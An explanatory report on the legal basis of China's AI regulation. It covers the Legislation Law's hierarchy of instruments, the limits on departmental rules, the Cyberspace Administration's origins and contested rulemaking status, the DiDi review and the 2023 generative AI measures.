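# Why China's AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration rather than national statutes

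## Who may make binding rules in China

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through rules from its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which often issues them together with ministries. These rules bind companies. The national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), had passed no general law on AI as of 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report on official plans to speed up such a law.

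Two days after that report, the NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that passes most statutes between the NPC's annual sessions, adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and activities in Antarctica. It also revised the Water Law and amended fifteen other laws in a single decision, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At the same meeting it took up AI through a treaty rather than a statute, ratifying the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization.

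China's AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration partly because of how Chinese law divides the power to make rules. This division matters most for the most serious risks, such as loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A government that promised to guard against loss of control would need a body with the legal power to impose duties on the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. Chinese bodies differ a good deal in the duties they may impose.

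### The order of legal instruments

Most of the order comes from the National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which dates from 2000 and which the NPC has amended twice, in 2015 and 2023. NPC Observer's *Amendments to China’s “Statutory Constitution” of Lawmaking* (2023), an analysis by a website that follows the legislature, gives the law a semi-constitutional status, because it divides lawmaking power among state bodies, regulates their procedures and ranks what they produce. From the top down, the instruments that matter for AI are these:

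| Instrument | Who issues it | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution (宪法) | NPC | Two-thirds of all deputies vote for an amendment |
| Statute (法律) | NPC or its Standing Committee | Majority of all members; the President signs |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council, the central government | The Premier signs |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | A ministry or another authorised central body | The body's leadership meeting decides; its head signs |
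| Normative document (规范性文件) | Government bodies at any level | The body publishes a notice or opinion |
| Technical standard (标准) | Standardisation authorities | The authority approves and publishes the text |

Each of the first four must conform to those above it. Rules from different departments have equal rank, and the State Council decides which one applies when two conflict.

The Legislation Law sets no readings or waiting periods for the last two. A normative document guides officials and companies and often restates existing duties. In November 2026, for example, the National Data Administration asked for public comment on draft "opinions" about data for AI, which contain twelve measures. etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that the draft tells AI companies not to generate content that endangers national security, which it describes as already prohibited by statutes and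 administrative regulations. Under the draft, reasonable precautions in line with those laws could count towards reducing or removing a company's liability.

A technical standard describes how to build or test something. Under China's Standardization Law, companies must meet mandatory standards, while recommended ones are voluntary in themselves. Either kind can gain force through a decision that refers to it. Under the Administrative Licensing Law (*中华人民共和国行政许可法*, National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2019), for example, officials use technical standards to inspect or test important equipment and products that directly affect public safety, then grant or refuse permission based on the result.

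### How a statute passes

The National People's Congress (NPC) makes the basic laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions. Its Standing Committee makes the others, and between NPC sessions it can amend the NPC's laws if it keeps their basic principles. A general AI law would most likely go to the Standing Committee.

The State Council, the Supreme People's Court, an NPC special committee or a group of ten Standing Committee members, among others, may submit a bill. The Council of Chairpersons, which leads the Standing Committee, decides whether the bill goes on the agenda. By default, the bill then has three readings at separate meetings. At the first, the sponsor explains the draft and members discuss it in groups. The draft normally goes out for at least 30 days of public comment after a meeting. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee collects the objections and redrafts the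 text. It reports on how it has dealt with the main issues at the second reading and gives its final report at the third, where members review the revised draft again. The bill needs the votes of a majority of all members, not only those present, to pass. The President then signs it. NPC Observer's guide to Chinese legislation calls this only a formality because the President has no veto.

According to NPC Observer, the three readings usually take six to fourteen months. That excludes the time before the first reading spent drafting the law and waiting for a place in the Standing Committee's five-year and annual legislative plans.

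A bill needs only two readings if the parties concerned broadly agree, and only one if they agree and the bill is very narrow or only amends part of an existing law. The new law on cross-border corruption took about ten weeks. It had its first reading on 25 August 2026, as Xinhua reported in *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the Standing Committee adopted it on 6 November, at its next regular session. Since 2023, a single reading has also been enough in an "emergency situation", even without agreement on the bill. NPC Observer is concerned that this emergency route removes public participation and leaves lawmakers less time for scrutiny. The route does not exclude AI, so a serious AI accident could in principle lead to a statute in one meeting.

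Chinese statutes are slow to pass when people disagree about them. Before 2023, a bill lapsed if it went two years without another reading. In April 2015 the State Council proposed abolishing the licence for inspecting and testing special equipment such as boilers and lifts. Many lawmakers worried about safety, no vote took place, and the bill expired in April 2017. A revision of the Securities Law faced the same deadline after the 2015 stock market crash, so the Standing Committee had to take it up again in 2017 although the disputes remained. The Council of Chairpersons can now extend such a bill past two years, but this does not make the law pass any sooner.

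National statutes can also regulate AI through provisions in laws on other subjects. Xinhua reported that the same August session considered a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles. Such a chapter requires agreement only about cars and roads, which is much less to agree on than a law covering every use of AI.

### What only a statute can govern

Article 11 of the Legislation Law lists the matters that only a statute may govern, including state sovereignty, the powers of state organs, crimes and punishments, limits on personal freedom, the basics of taxation, the taking of private property, and the basic civil, economic and judicial systems. The list covers subjects of government rather than particular technologies or industries, so it does not mention AI, cars or medicines.

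Whether a provision needs a statute depends on what it would do. Prison for training a dangerous model would need one because it creates a crime. So would a special tax on computing power, or a power for the state to requisition a private company's data centre in an emergency. A duty to test a model, label its output or report an accident falls under none of the named headings reserved for statutes, so a lower instrument can impose it if it has a proper legal basis. The list ends with a catch-all for other matters that require a statute, but it gives no test for identifying them. A lawyer could argue that AI has become important enough to belong there, which the text neither supports nor rules out.

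The NPC or its Standing Committee may pass a decision authorising the State Council to regulate part of a reserved matter before there is a statute. Crimes and punishments, limits on personal freedom and political rights, and the judicial system cannot be delegated this way. The decision must state its purpose, scope and duration (at most five years, unless the decision provides otherwise), and the State Council may not pass the power on.

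These safeguards cover formal decisions, but a great deal of delegation happens through single clauses in ordinary statutes that require a department to work out the details. In *法条授权行政立法的规范化*, an article on delegation by statutory clause, the legal scholar Wang Kewen (2024) argues that these clauses hand over far more matters, and more varied ones, than formal decisions do, with almost no general rules to limit them. He adds that in practice it is hard to tell a clause that lets a department carry out a statute from one that lets it create new duties. Wang wants the limits on formal decisions to apply to these clauses too, and wants each clause to be necessary, clear and cautious. His argument bears directly on AI because, where the legislature has passed no AI law, a regulator looks for its mandate in clauses of statutes on other subjects, and the wording of those clauses determines how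 far it may go.

### Regulations and rules from the government

The State Council may issue administrative regulations to carry out statutes or to address matters within its constitutional powers of administration. Its departments and legislative office draft the text and normally publish it for comment. The Legislation Law sets no general deadline for this work. But when a statute requires a supporting regulation, the responsible body must issue it within one year of the statute taking effect or explain the delay to the Standing Committee.

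Departmental rules come from lower down. Ministries, commissions, the central bank, the National Audit Office and agencies directly under the State Council with administrative functions may all issue them. In 2023 the NPC added bodies "prescribed by law". NPC Observer gives as an example the State Cryptography Administration, a Communist Party body with only a nominal state identity, which had gained its rulemaking power through the Cryptography Law. (The CAC's own case has a history of its own.)

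The procedure comes from the State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), the revised version of a regulation on how departments make rules. The department drafts the text, consults other departments whose work it affects, and publishes the draft for comment, generally for at least 30 days. Its own legal office reviews the result, a meeting of the department's leadership decides, and the head of the department signs. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication, or at once if it concerns national security or if waiting would make it harder to carry out. The comment period and the wait after publication add up to about two months. The difference in time from a national statute matters less than the fact that nobody outside the executive votes on the text.

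The same regulation explains why so many Chinese AI rules carry several signatures. When a matter falls within the powers of two or more departments and it is too early for an administrative regulation, the departments must issue a rule jointly, and a rule issued by one of them alone is void. AI touches industry, policing, broadcasting and education, among other fields, so joint rules are often legally required. A rule's title also indicates its rank. Departments may call their rules "provisions" (规定) or "measures" (办法), but they may not use the title 条例, which usually marks a higher-ranking instrument and which English translations tend to render as "regulations".

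Supervision also stays mostly inside the government. Departments report their rules to the State Council within 30 days of publishing them, and the State Council can change or annul any rule it finds inappropriate. A company or citizen who thinks a rule conflicts with a statute may ask the State Council in writing to review it. The Standing Committee's review procedure covers administrative and local regulations, but not departmental rules. This may change. Yicai's *全国人大常委会将推进制定备案审查专门法律* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Standing Committee was studying a statute to connect the separate review systems of legislatures, governments, supervisory commissions, courts and prosecutors.

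The Communist Party leads both the national legislature and the government departments, so it can use either a statute or a departmental rule, whichever suits its purpose. Article 3 of the Legislation Law places all legislation under the Party's leadership, and the State Council's rulemaking regulation requires departmental rules to carry out the Party's policies and decisions. Departments must report major economic and social rules to the Party committee at their own level, and rules that support political legislation to that committee or to the Party's central leadership. Party policy also influences which statutes get priority. The 2023 amendments to the Legislation Law direct the Standing Committee to prioritize "key, emerging, and foreign-related fields". NPC Observer counts AI among the emerging fields and traces the phrase to a 2021 plan for the rule of law and to the report of the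 20th Party Congress.

### What a departmental rule cannot do

Departmental rules can be made quickly, but their legal power is limited. Without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order, a departmental rule may not reduce the rights of citizens or organisations, add to their obligations, enlarge the department's own powers or cut back its duties. This limit is strict on paper, but its effect in practice depends on what counts as a basis. A State Council decision is enough, even without a statute, and a loosely worded clause of the kind that Wang criticises may also be enough. The limit therefore does much less to restrain a regulator that has a vague mandate than one that has none.

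The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国行政处罚法* (2021), the Administrative Penalty Law, governs who may create penalties and leaves the ceiling for fines in departmental rules to the State Council. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice to ministries and local governments, allows a departmental rule to create a fine of up to 100,000 yuan where no statute or administrative regulation exists yet and the need is urgent. That fine may not exceed what existing statutes and regulations impose for similar conduct. The ceiling rises to 200,000 yuan for violations that involve people's life and health or financial security and that have harmful consequences. Higher fines need the State Council's approval.

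Where a statute or administrative regulation already provides a fine, the rule must stay within the acts, types of penalty and amounts laid down there. The notice treats fines that a department creates on its own as temporary. If such a fine needs to continue and should have a stronger legal basis, the department should ask for a statute or an administrative regulation. Normative documents may not create penalties, and drafters may not avoid these limits by renaming a penalty. Because 100,000 yuan is trivial for a large technology company, a regulator that wants to threaten one with a serious fine must rely on a higher law or persuade the State Council to approve the fine.

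The law is even stricter on licences, which a departmental rule cannot create. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a statute can create a licence, and so can an administrative regulation if no statute exists. The State Council can also create one by decision where necessary, but unless the licence is temporary, it must then promptly propose a statute or issue a regulation. A provincial government's rules, unlike a national ministry's, can create a temporary licence where no higher law exists and the need is immediate, but the licence needs local legislation to continue beyond a year. Departments may only specify how a licence created by a higher law works, and they may not add conditions that conflict with that law.

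The CAC cannot create a new licence by rule without a higher law behind it, and this limit probably matters most for frontier AI. Suppose the CAC wanted to forbid companies to train models above a certain size without its approval. The law defines a licence as permission to carry out a specific activity, which an agency gives on application and after examination. The approval would fit that definition, so the CAC could not require it by rule alone. A duty to register an AI service with the agency, known as filing (备案), differs from a licence as long as the agency only takes note of the registration. If officials examine the application and a company cannot launch until they accept it, filing becomes hard to distinguish from a licence.

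## How the Cyberspace Administration got the power to make rules

The CAC began as a propaganda office. The State Council's General Office set it up in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office (国家互联网信息办公室), inside the State Council Information Office, which was the government name of the Communist Party's External Propaganda Office. The new office had to coordinate the many agencies then policing the internet, manage online news and government propaganda, and punish websites that broke the rules. Its first director also ran the External Propaganda Office and was a deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley traces this history in *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The history matters because the CAC later came to regulate AI through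 its original work of controlling what people read online.

### One sentence from the State Council

In February 2014 a new Party body, the Central Leading Small Group for Cybersecurity and Informatization, held its first meeting. Xi Jinping chaired the group, and Premier Li Keqiang was one of its two vice chairs. The Party merged the State Internet Information Office with the group's office and put a senior propaganda official in charge of both.

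In August 2014 the State Council gave the merged office a legal mandate. The one-sentence notice, translated in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014), puts the "re-established" office in charge of managing internet information content nationwide, and of supervision and law enforcement. Xinhua's *New office to regulate Internet content in China* (2014) linked the notice to false reports and libel on Chinese social media. The office kept its Chinese name, but its official English name became the Cyberspace Administration of China.

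The notice does not mention making rules, cybersecurity, personal data or algorithms. But a State Council decision is a sufficient basis for a departmental rule that adds to companies' duties, and the CAC has used the notice that way. In May 2017 it issued a rule on online news services whose first article cites the notice alongside the Cybersecurity Law and an older instrument on internet services (DigiChina's translation, *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations*, 2017).

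The CAC interpreted its power over online content to include AI that recommends or generates content, according to Rogier Creemers, a scholar of modern China at Leiden University whom Kuo interviewed in late 2023 for *In a League of Its Own*. That interpretation fits a chatbot, whose answers are text that people read online. It is much harder to apply to a model that a company is still training and has not shown to the public. Someone worried about loss of control would want developers to have duties at that stage too, but power over online content offers little basis for imposing them.

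### What three statutes added

The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 gave the CAC a basis in statute. It assigns powers to the "state cybersecurity and information departments" (国家网信部门), a phrase that lawyers generally take to mean the CAC and, where appropriate, its local branches. These departments plan and coordinate cybersecurity work across the government, including standards for critical network equipment and security reviews of data leaving the country. According to Creemers, the law also confirmed the CAC as the main regulator of online content, since it treats undesirable content as a cybersecurity risk. (The legislature amended the law in 2025 to add an article on AI.)

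Other agencies did not defer to the CAC just because it was the coordinator. Creemers describes years of conflict over data protection between the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and says few regulations came out of that period. In 2021 the legislature tried to clarify the division of work with two statutes. The Data Security Law made the CAC the coordinator for online data security and let it regulate exports of important data together with State Council departments. The Personal Information Protection Law put the CAC in charge of planning, coordinating and supervising the protection of personal information.

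Horsley distinguishes the power to coordinate from the power to make rules, and she found the CAC's own rulemaking power unclear outside online content and cross-border data transfers. The agency seems to have been careful about this in the autumn of 2021. In October it published draft measures on data exports in its own name and cited all three statutes as its authority. In November it published a broader draft regulation to implement the three statutes, but for that one it cited the State Council's legislative plan for the year, which made the CAC the lead drafter.

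None of these mandates gave the CAC authority over AI as such. Before 2025, the agency had to base any AI rule on what a system did with content, data or personal information, or on how it affected network security. It could still regulate most commercial AI services, because most involve at least one of these areas.

### One institution with two names

On 21 March 2018, the Party's Central Committee announced a large restructuring of Party and state bodies. The restructuring turned the leading group into the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and gave it an office, which is the same institution as the CAC. DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, a commentary written days later, predicted that the upgrade would bring more resources and more power within the bureaucracy, and that the Party would find it easier to regulate cyberspace despite power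 struggles among lower-level bodies.

The State Council published a companion notice on its own structure the next day. The notice lists the CAC without the bullet that marks the State Council's component bodies. It explains that the CAC and the commission's office are one institution with two nameplates, and that this institution is among those directly under the Central Committee. Horsley takes this as formal confirmation that the CAC is outside the State Council system. The State Council had given the CAC its mandate in 2014, less than four years before the notice.

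The agency's Party name usually comes first. In December, the Party journal *Qiushi* published *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), an article on governing the online environment by Zhuang Rongwen, who has run the agency since 2018. The journal introduced him first as deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, then as director of the commission's office, and last as director of the CAC. Zhuang wrote that governance was expanding from information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents. He evidently regards AI as part of the agency's existing work.

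The State Council still appoints the CAC's leaders to their state posts. In September 2026 it made Zhang Yongjun a deputy director, replacing Niu Yibing, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). Horsley found that it had also appointed the leaders in office in 2022, though in each case the Party post was announced before the state appointment.

It is hard to establish who leads the commission above them. Xi Jinping chaired it in 2018, and Creemers still named him as chair in late 2023. But in March 2024, the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say* cited three unnamed officials who said that Xi had handed the post to Cai Qi. One of them dated the change to the first half of 2023. The Party had not announced the change. It normally reveals such posts in official reports of meetings, but the report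 of a cybersecurity meeting in July 2023 said only that Cai was the most senior official present and had read out a directive from Xi.

Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping’s ‘chief of staff’ Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm*, reported in June that Cai still sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, and had taken over the Party's main school for officials. Her report does not mention the cyberspace commission. Cai is probably still the commission's head, but the evidence comes from unnamed sources cited by a newspaper two years earlier. Those sources also said that Cai answers to Xi and keeps him informed of the commission's decisions, so if they were right, the change may matter less than it appears to. One source said that most of the commission's work involved spreading the Party's messages on internet platforms, which is very different from evaluating frontier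 AI.

### DiDi

In 2021 the CAC took far-reaching action against the ride-hailing company DiDi without a clear rule to act under. It opened its first cybersecurity review on 2 July, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange, and stopped the company from registering new users during the review. Soon afterwards it ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps, saying they collected personal information illegally.

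The legal basis for the review was doubtful. Horsley writes that companies did not then need Chinese government approval to sell shares in the United States. Cybersecurity reviews covered purchases of products and services that might endanger cybersecurity, which does not seem to include share sales. On 10 July, eight days after opening the review, the CAC proposed revising the rules so that operators of critical information infrastructure with personal information on more than a million people would need a review before listing abroad. The CAC issued the draft alone, although Horsley reads the Cybersecurity Law as requiring it to act jointly with other regulators.

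The review took more than a year, although the general time limit was 45 days, or up to three and a half months in contested cases. Even the revised rules allowed only five months. In July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi about US$1.2 billion for violating the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. An unnamed official listed many unlawful acts in a published Q&A but did not explain what had triggered the review. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so outsiders could not check the exact legal basis of the fine.

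Horsley suggests that politics may have mattered more than data security. DiDi had reportedly gone ahead with its share sale after the regulator asked it to wait, and Party policy at the time called for closer scrutiny of data crossing the border. The CAC still cited statutes for the fine. It needed them because a departmental rule can normally create a fine of no more than 100,000 yuan by itself, and Creemers puts this one at 8 billion yuan. But the agency opened the review before it proposed the rule that would have covered it. The CAC might well do the same if a frontier AI model caused serious alarm in Beijing.

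### Whether a Party office can issue departmental rules

The CAC publishes its rules as departmental rules, and ordinary companies treat them as binding. Horsley's 2022 article raises the possibility that they are not departmental rules. Such rules come from the State Council's administrative agencies. If the CAC belongs to the Central Committee, it would appear not to be one of those agencies, even when it performs state functions.

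She finds support for this in the wording of statutes. The laws that give the CAC its powers refer to the CAC and "State Council departments". If the CAC were one of those departments, one would expect "other State Council departments". The Personal Information Protection Law also has a list of statutes, administrative regulations and provisions of the CAC, where the usual list ends with departmental rules. This suggests that the drafters may not have considered CAC provisions to be departmental rules.

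Horsley considers several other ways to classify the Cyberspace Administration's rules. They could be normative documents, which would not legally bind companies. They could be internal Party regulations, which traditionally apply only to Party members, although the Party increasingly uses them in areas it once left to the state. Or the legislature could eventually recognise them as a separate category, as it did with the regulations of the State Supervision Commission, the anti-corruption body that shares its offices with the Party's discipline inspectors.

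The textual evidence is suggestive but not very strong. A drafter who wanted only the CAC to be able to make exceptions to the Personal Information Protection Law would also have written "CAC provisions". The agency also mostly behaves like a ministry when it makes rules. It publishes drafts and usually allows 30 days for comment, though sometimes fewer. But it had not published its own rulemaking procedures or an annual rulemaking agenda, both of which State Council agencies commonly publish.

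The 2023 amendment to Article 91 of the Legislation Law, which took effect seven months after Horsley's article, extended rulemaking power to bodies "prescribed by law". An agency no longer needs a place on the State Council's organisation chart to make rules, which removes the main premise of the argument. NPC Observer regards the amendment as more than technical, saying that it explicitly lets the Standing Committee create additional rulemaking bodies and implicitly makes those bodies follow the Legislation Law's requirements on procedure and substance. The second effect would limit the CAC's freedom, since the agency could not claim the power to make rules and also claim that, as a Party office, it is exempt from those requirements.

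The CAC's claim to qualify is stronger in some fields than in others. Like the State Cryptography Administration, it can sometimes point to a statute. The Data Security Law, for example, requires it to regulate exports of important data. Its case is weaker for online content, the power its AI rules grew from, because that mandate began as a State Council notice, which is not a statute. The CAC could argue that the Cybersecurity Law has since confirmed the mandate, and that once any statute makes it a rulemaking body, Article 91 covers everything within its powers. A stricter reading would require a statutory basis for each subject, and the phrase "prescribed by law" fits either interpretation.

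Whether the CAC has the power to issue departmental rules matters less in practice when it issues a rule jointly. If the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also signs an AI rule, for example, at least one signatory undisputedly has that power. The ministry can only act within its own field, so its signature probably doesn't fix every legal defect, but a company would find it much harder to argue that the whole document binds nobody than if the CAC had issued it alone.

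The CAC also adopted new enforcement procedures on 18 March 2023, three days after the amended Legislation Law took effect. Its earlier procedures, from 2017, dealt with online content, and Horsley had criticised the agency for not updating them after the legislature overhauled the Administrative Penalty Law in 2021. The new procedures cover the CAC's wider work. They apply to the central agency as well as to local offices, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Procedural Rules for Cyber Law Enforcement*.

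WilmerHale's *China's CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures*, a law firm's note to clients, describes what a company facing a penalty can now expect. Officials must tell the company what penalty they propose and why, and they may not issue the decision if they refuse to hear its response. Before a large fine or an order to stop operating, the company has five working days to ask for a public hearing. A qualified lawyer must check decisions in cases that are difficult or of major public interest. The CAC should decide within 90 days of opening a case, but it may add 60 days if the case is complex and extend the time again if it is extremely complex.

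These procedures make the CAC look more like an ordinary administrative agency, which weakens Horsley's account of it. However, they do not settle whether the CAC has the legal power to make rules, because the CAC issued them itself and, as WilmerHale notes, they do not substantively expand its authority. They also leave some of the strongest measures to other authorities. Under the September 2022 draft, translated in DigiChina's *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022), the CAC would have to pass a case to the telecommunications authority if the law required that authority to close a website or revoke its telecommunications licence.

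### Who can overturn a CAC rule

The State Council can annul departmental rules, and it updated its system for reviewing them in a regulation that took effect in November 2024, as NPC Observer Monthly's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* (2024) explains. The Ministry of Justice conducts the reviews. It apparently must review every newly filed rule, generally within two months, and may also review all existing rules on a subject it chooses. It checks whether a rule exceeds the issuing body's powers or conflicts with higher law, whether its measures serve its stated purpose, and whether it conforms to the Party leadership's major decisions. If the ministry finds a problem, it can ask the issuing body for a correction, informally or in writing, and can take the matter to the State Council if that body does not comply.

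In 2023, under the older regulation, this review led the ministry to report 75 problematic pieces of legislation, including 23 rules by government departments or local governments that the issuing bodies then corrected. Applying the review to the CAC would be politically risky, because the ministry would be asking for changes from the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping has chaired and that a member of the Politburo Standing Committee probably leads now. The test of conformity with Party decisions would seldom help a challenger, since much of the CAC's work is carrying out those decisions. Quiet pressure from other ministries while a rule is still in draft is probably a more realistic check.

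The NPC Standing Committee oversees departmental rules only indirectly and cannot annul them outright. The 2024 regulation lets the Ministry of Justice conduct research and reviews jointly with other reviewing bodies, so the legislature's staff could raise a concern about a CAC rule that way. The Standing Committee could also pass a statute that contradicts the rule, which would override it but take longer.

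Courts offer even less of a check on the CAC's rules, because under China's Administrative Litigation Law they do not hear lawsuits against departmental rules as such. A company would have to challenge a penalty or another decision that applied the rule to it. The CAC's 2017 procedures and the 2022 draft of their replacement both recognized this right, but under the draft a lawsuit would not normally suspend the penalty.

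It is uncertain whether a court would allow such a case. In 2019 a Harbin court held that the city's internet information office, a local counterpart of the CAC, was not an administrative organ and could not be sued. A 2020 Shanghai judgment is weak evidence for the opposite view. A resident had sued that city's internet information office over a request for government information, and the office apparently did not dispute that it could be a defendant. The court dismissed the case because the law did not require disclosure. It treated the office as a body that can be sued but, as far as Horsley's account shows, did not have to decide the point.

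Horsley found no case against the central CAC. Courts may be unable to review some of its decisions anyway. She writes that data security reviews are final, and that cybersecurity reviews like DiDi's possibly are too. A company that disputes a security assessment of its data exports can only ask the CAC to reassess, and the second result is final. The State Council has said that joint Party–state bodies should in principle count as administrative organs when they independently perform statutory functions in their own name. A company suing the CAC today could rely on that principle and on the agency's own 2023 procedures, but it would still have to persuade a court to accept the case.

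## The 2023 generative AI measures

The CAC's central AI rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), which cover chatbots, image generators and similar services. In 2023, the agency went from a public draft to a final text in three months. It could move that fast partly because it had already issued two rules on algorithms, both of which began as attempts to control what people saw online.

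On 31 December 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies signed a rule on recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products that an app shows each user. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, traces the rule to the Party's alarm about Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm decided which stories readers saw. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he writes that the Party feared losing its ability to set a single narrative. The rule requires platforms to let staff intervene in lists of top searches and to "actively transmit positive energy", and it never uses the term "artificial intelligence". The drafters also added protections for workers' pay and rest, after a 2020 magazine article on how delivery apps' algorithms endangered food couriers led to a public outcry.

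The other rule covers "deep synthesis", meaning the use of deep learning to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. The CAC was worried about deepfakes, but companies persuaded it to use the less ominous term. It signed the rule with the industry and public security ministries on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CAC officials soon judged the rule insufficient. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, explains that labels work better against fake videos than against text from a general-purpose chatbot, and that the rule covered only services provided through the internet.

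### What changed between April and July

The CAC published its draft on generative AI on 11 April 2023, in its own name. The final text is dated 10 July, carries seven signatures and took effect on 15 August. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has English translations of both: AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is the draft and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) the final version. The main differences are these:

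| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
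| Unlawful output | Providers filter it and prevent repeats within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Users' identity | Users give their real identity | Providers sign service agreements with registered users |
| Security assessment and filing | Every service, before it opens to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
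| Fine created by the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft's requirement that output be true and accurate was the hardest for companies to meet. Language models sometimes make false statements, which Sheehan called an unsolved technical problem, so every chatbot on the market would have broken the rule as soon as it took effect. A company could comply with a duty to take effective measures, though.

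Some of the other concessions are smaller than they look. The deep synthesis rule still requires users to register under their real names, and it covers most chatbots, so deleting the same requirement from the Measures probably changed little. The list of forbidden political content stayed almost the same. The final text also added two duties. Providers must report unlawful content to the authorities, and the CAC must notify other agencies when a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, after which those agencies take technical measures against it. The CAC mostly gave way on research and on requirements that engineers could not meet, and it gave up very little of its control over content.

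The final July text also added promises to industry. It calls for "tolerant and cautious" supervision and encourages shared computing power and wider access to public data for training.

### Who softened the draft

The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, signed the final text, as did the ministries of education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Of these, only the industry and public security ministries had signed the two earlier rules. The ministries responsible for growth and research may have signed in return for the CAC dropping research from the rule and adding the passages on computing power and data.

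Sheehan's general account partly supports this. He writes that the CAC drafted the earlier rules alone, though often with help from experts at institutes attached to other ministries. It then brought those ministries in as co-signatories to win their support and make enforcement easier. He also describes Chinese ministries as competitive and quarrelsome. But he wrote this before the final text came out, and the signatures may simply reflect its scope, since a text about schools, broadcasting and computing infrastructure had to be a joint rule anyway. Companies and scholars were also lobbying against the draft in those same months, so the changes could equally reflect successful lobbying or a bargain between ministries.

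Sheehan describes AI rulemaking as a funnel with four layers. Events create a problem, and Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities define what kind of problem it is. Scholars, journalists and companies then debate solutions, and the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into a text. A proposal may move back and forth between the layers several times. ChatGPT was the event that led to the Measures. Much of the debate before the earlier rules took place among academics and at bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The academy's specialists worked closely with the CAC.

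His most contested claim is that Xi did not direct the AI rules in any detail. He argues that state media did not credit Xi with them, as they often do with other policies, and that the rules lack the uncompromising approach typical of his interventions. Both arguments rely on the absence of signs of Xi's involvement, though outsiders probably can't get much better evidence. The softening of the rules between April and July fits his view, since officials would have been unlikely to rewrite a text that Xi had dictated. But the leadership could still have given a general instruction to go easier on industry, because the Chinese economy was weak in 2023 and it wanted growth.

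Sheehan also explains that the CAC keeps writing rules of this kind because it regulates one group of applications at a time and issues another rule when the last one proves inadequate. Each rule can reuse tools from earlier ones, especially the algorithm registry, a database that the recommendation rule created. The officials learn as they go. When CAC staff first met companies to discuss their registry entries, the staff reportedly understood so little of the technology that the companies resorted to metaphors to explain it.

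### Penalties borrowed from statutes

Article 1 of the Measures lists four statutes as their basis: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. The draft had cited only the first three. The fourth may have been added because the science ministry signed the Measures, and it fits the final version's new commitment to encouraging innovation.

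Under Article 21, authorities punish a breach of the Measures according to the same four laws and any other relevant statute or administrative regulation. The Measures' own penalties apply only when none of these has a penalty for the conduct. Authorities can then issue a warning, publicly criticize the company or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service.

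The penalty depends heavily on which duty a company breaks. If it illegally gives users' conversations to someone else, it can be punished under the Personal Information Protection Law, one of the three statutes the CAC used to fine DiDi 8 billion yuan. If it does nothing to make its chatbot more reliable, it breaks Article 4 of the Measures, but a regulator would have to find a penalty for that in a statute. If there is none, the company gets a warning and a deadline to fix the problem.

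The fine in the April draft was capped at the usual ceiling for departmental rules, so the CAC lost little by removing it. Suspension is a far more serious threat, but its legal basis is weaker. The Administrative Penalty Law allows departmental rules to create warnings, public criticism and limited fines, but not orders to stop business. A company could argue that suspending its only product amounts to such an order. The CAC could answer that it is merely correcting a violation, or that the Cybersecurity Law already allows suspension for the conduct in question.

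### How a company files a service

Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define the phrase. It plainly covers a chatbot that anyone can ask about politics, but it might not cover a tool that only sharpens photographs.

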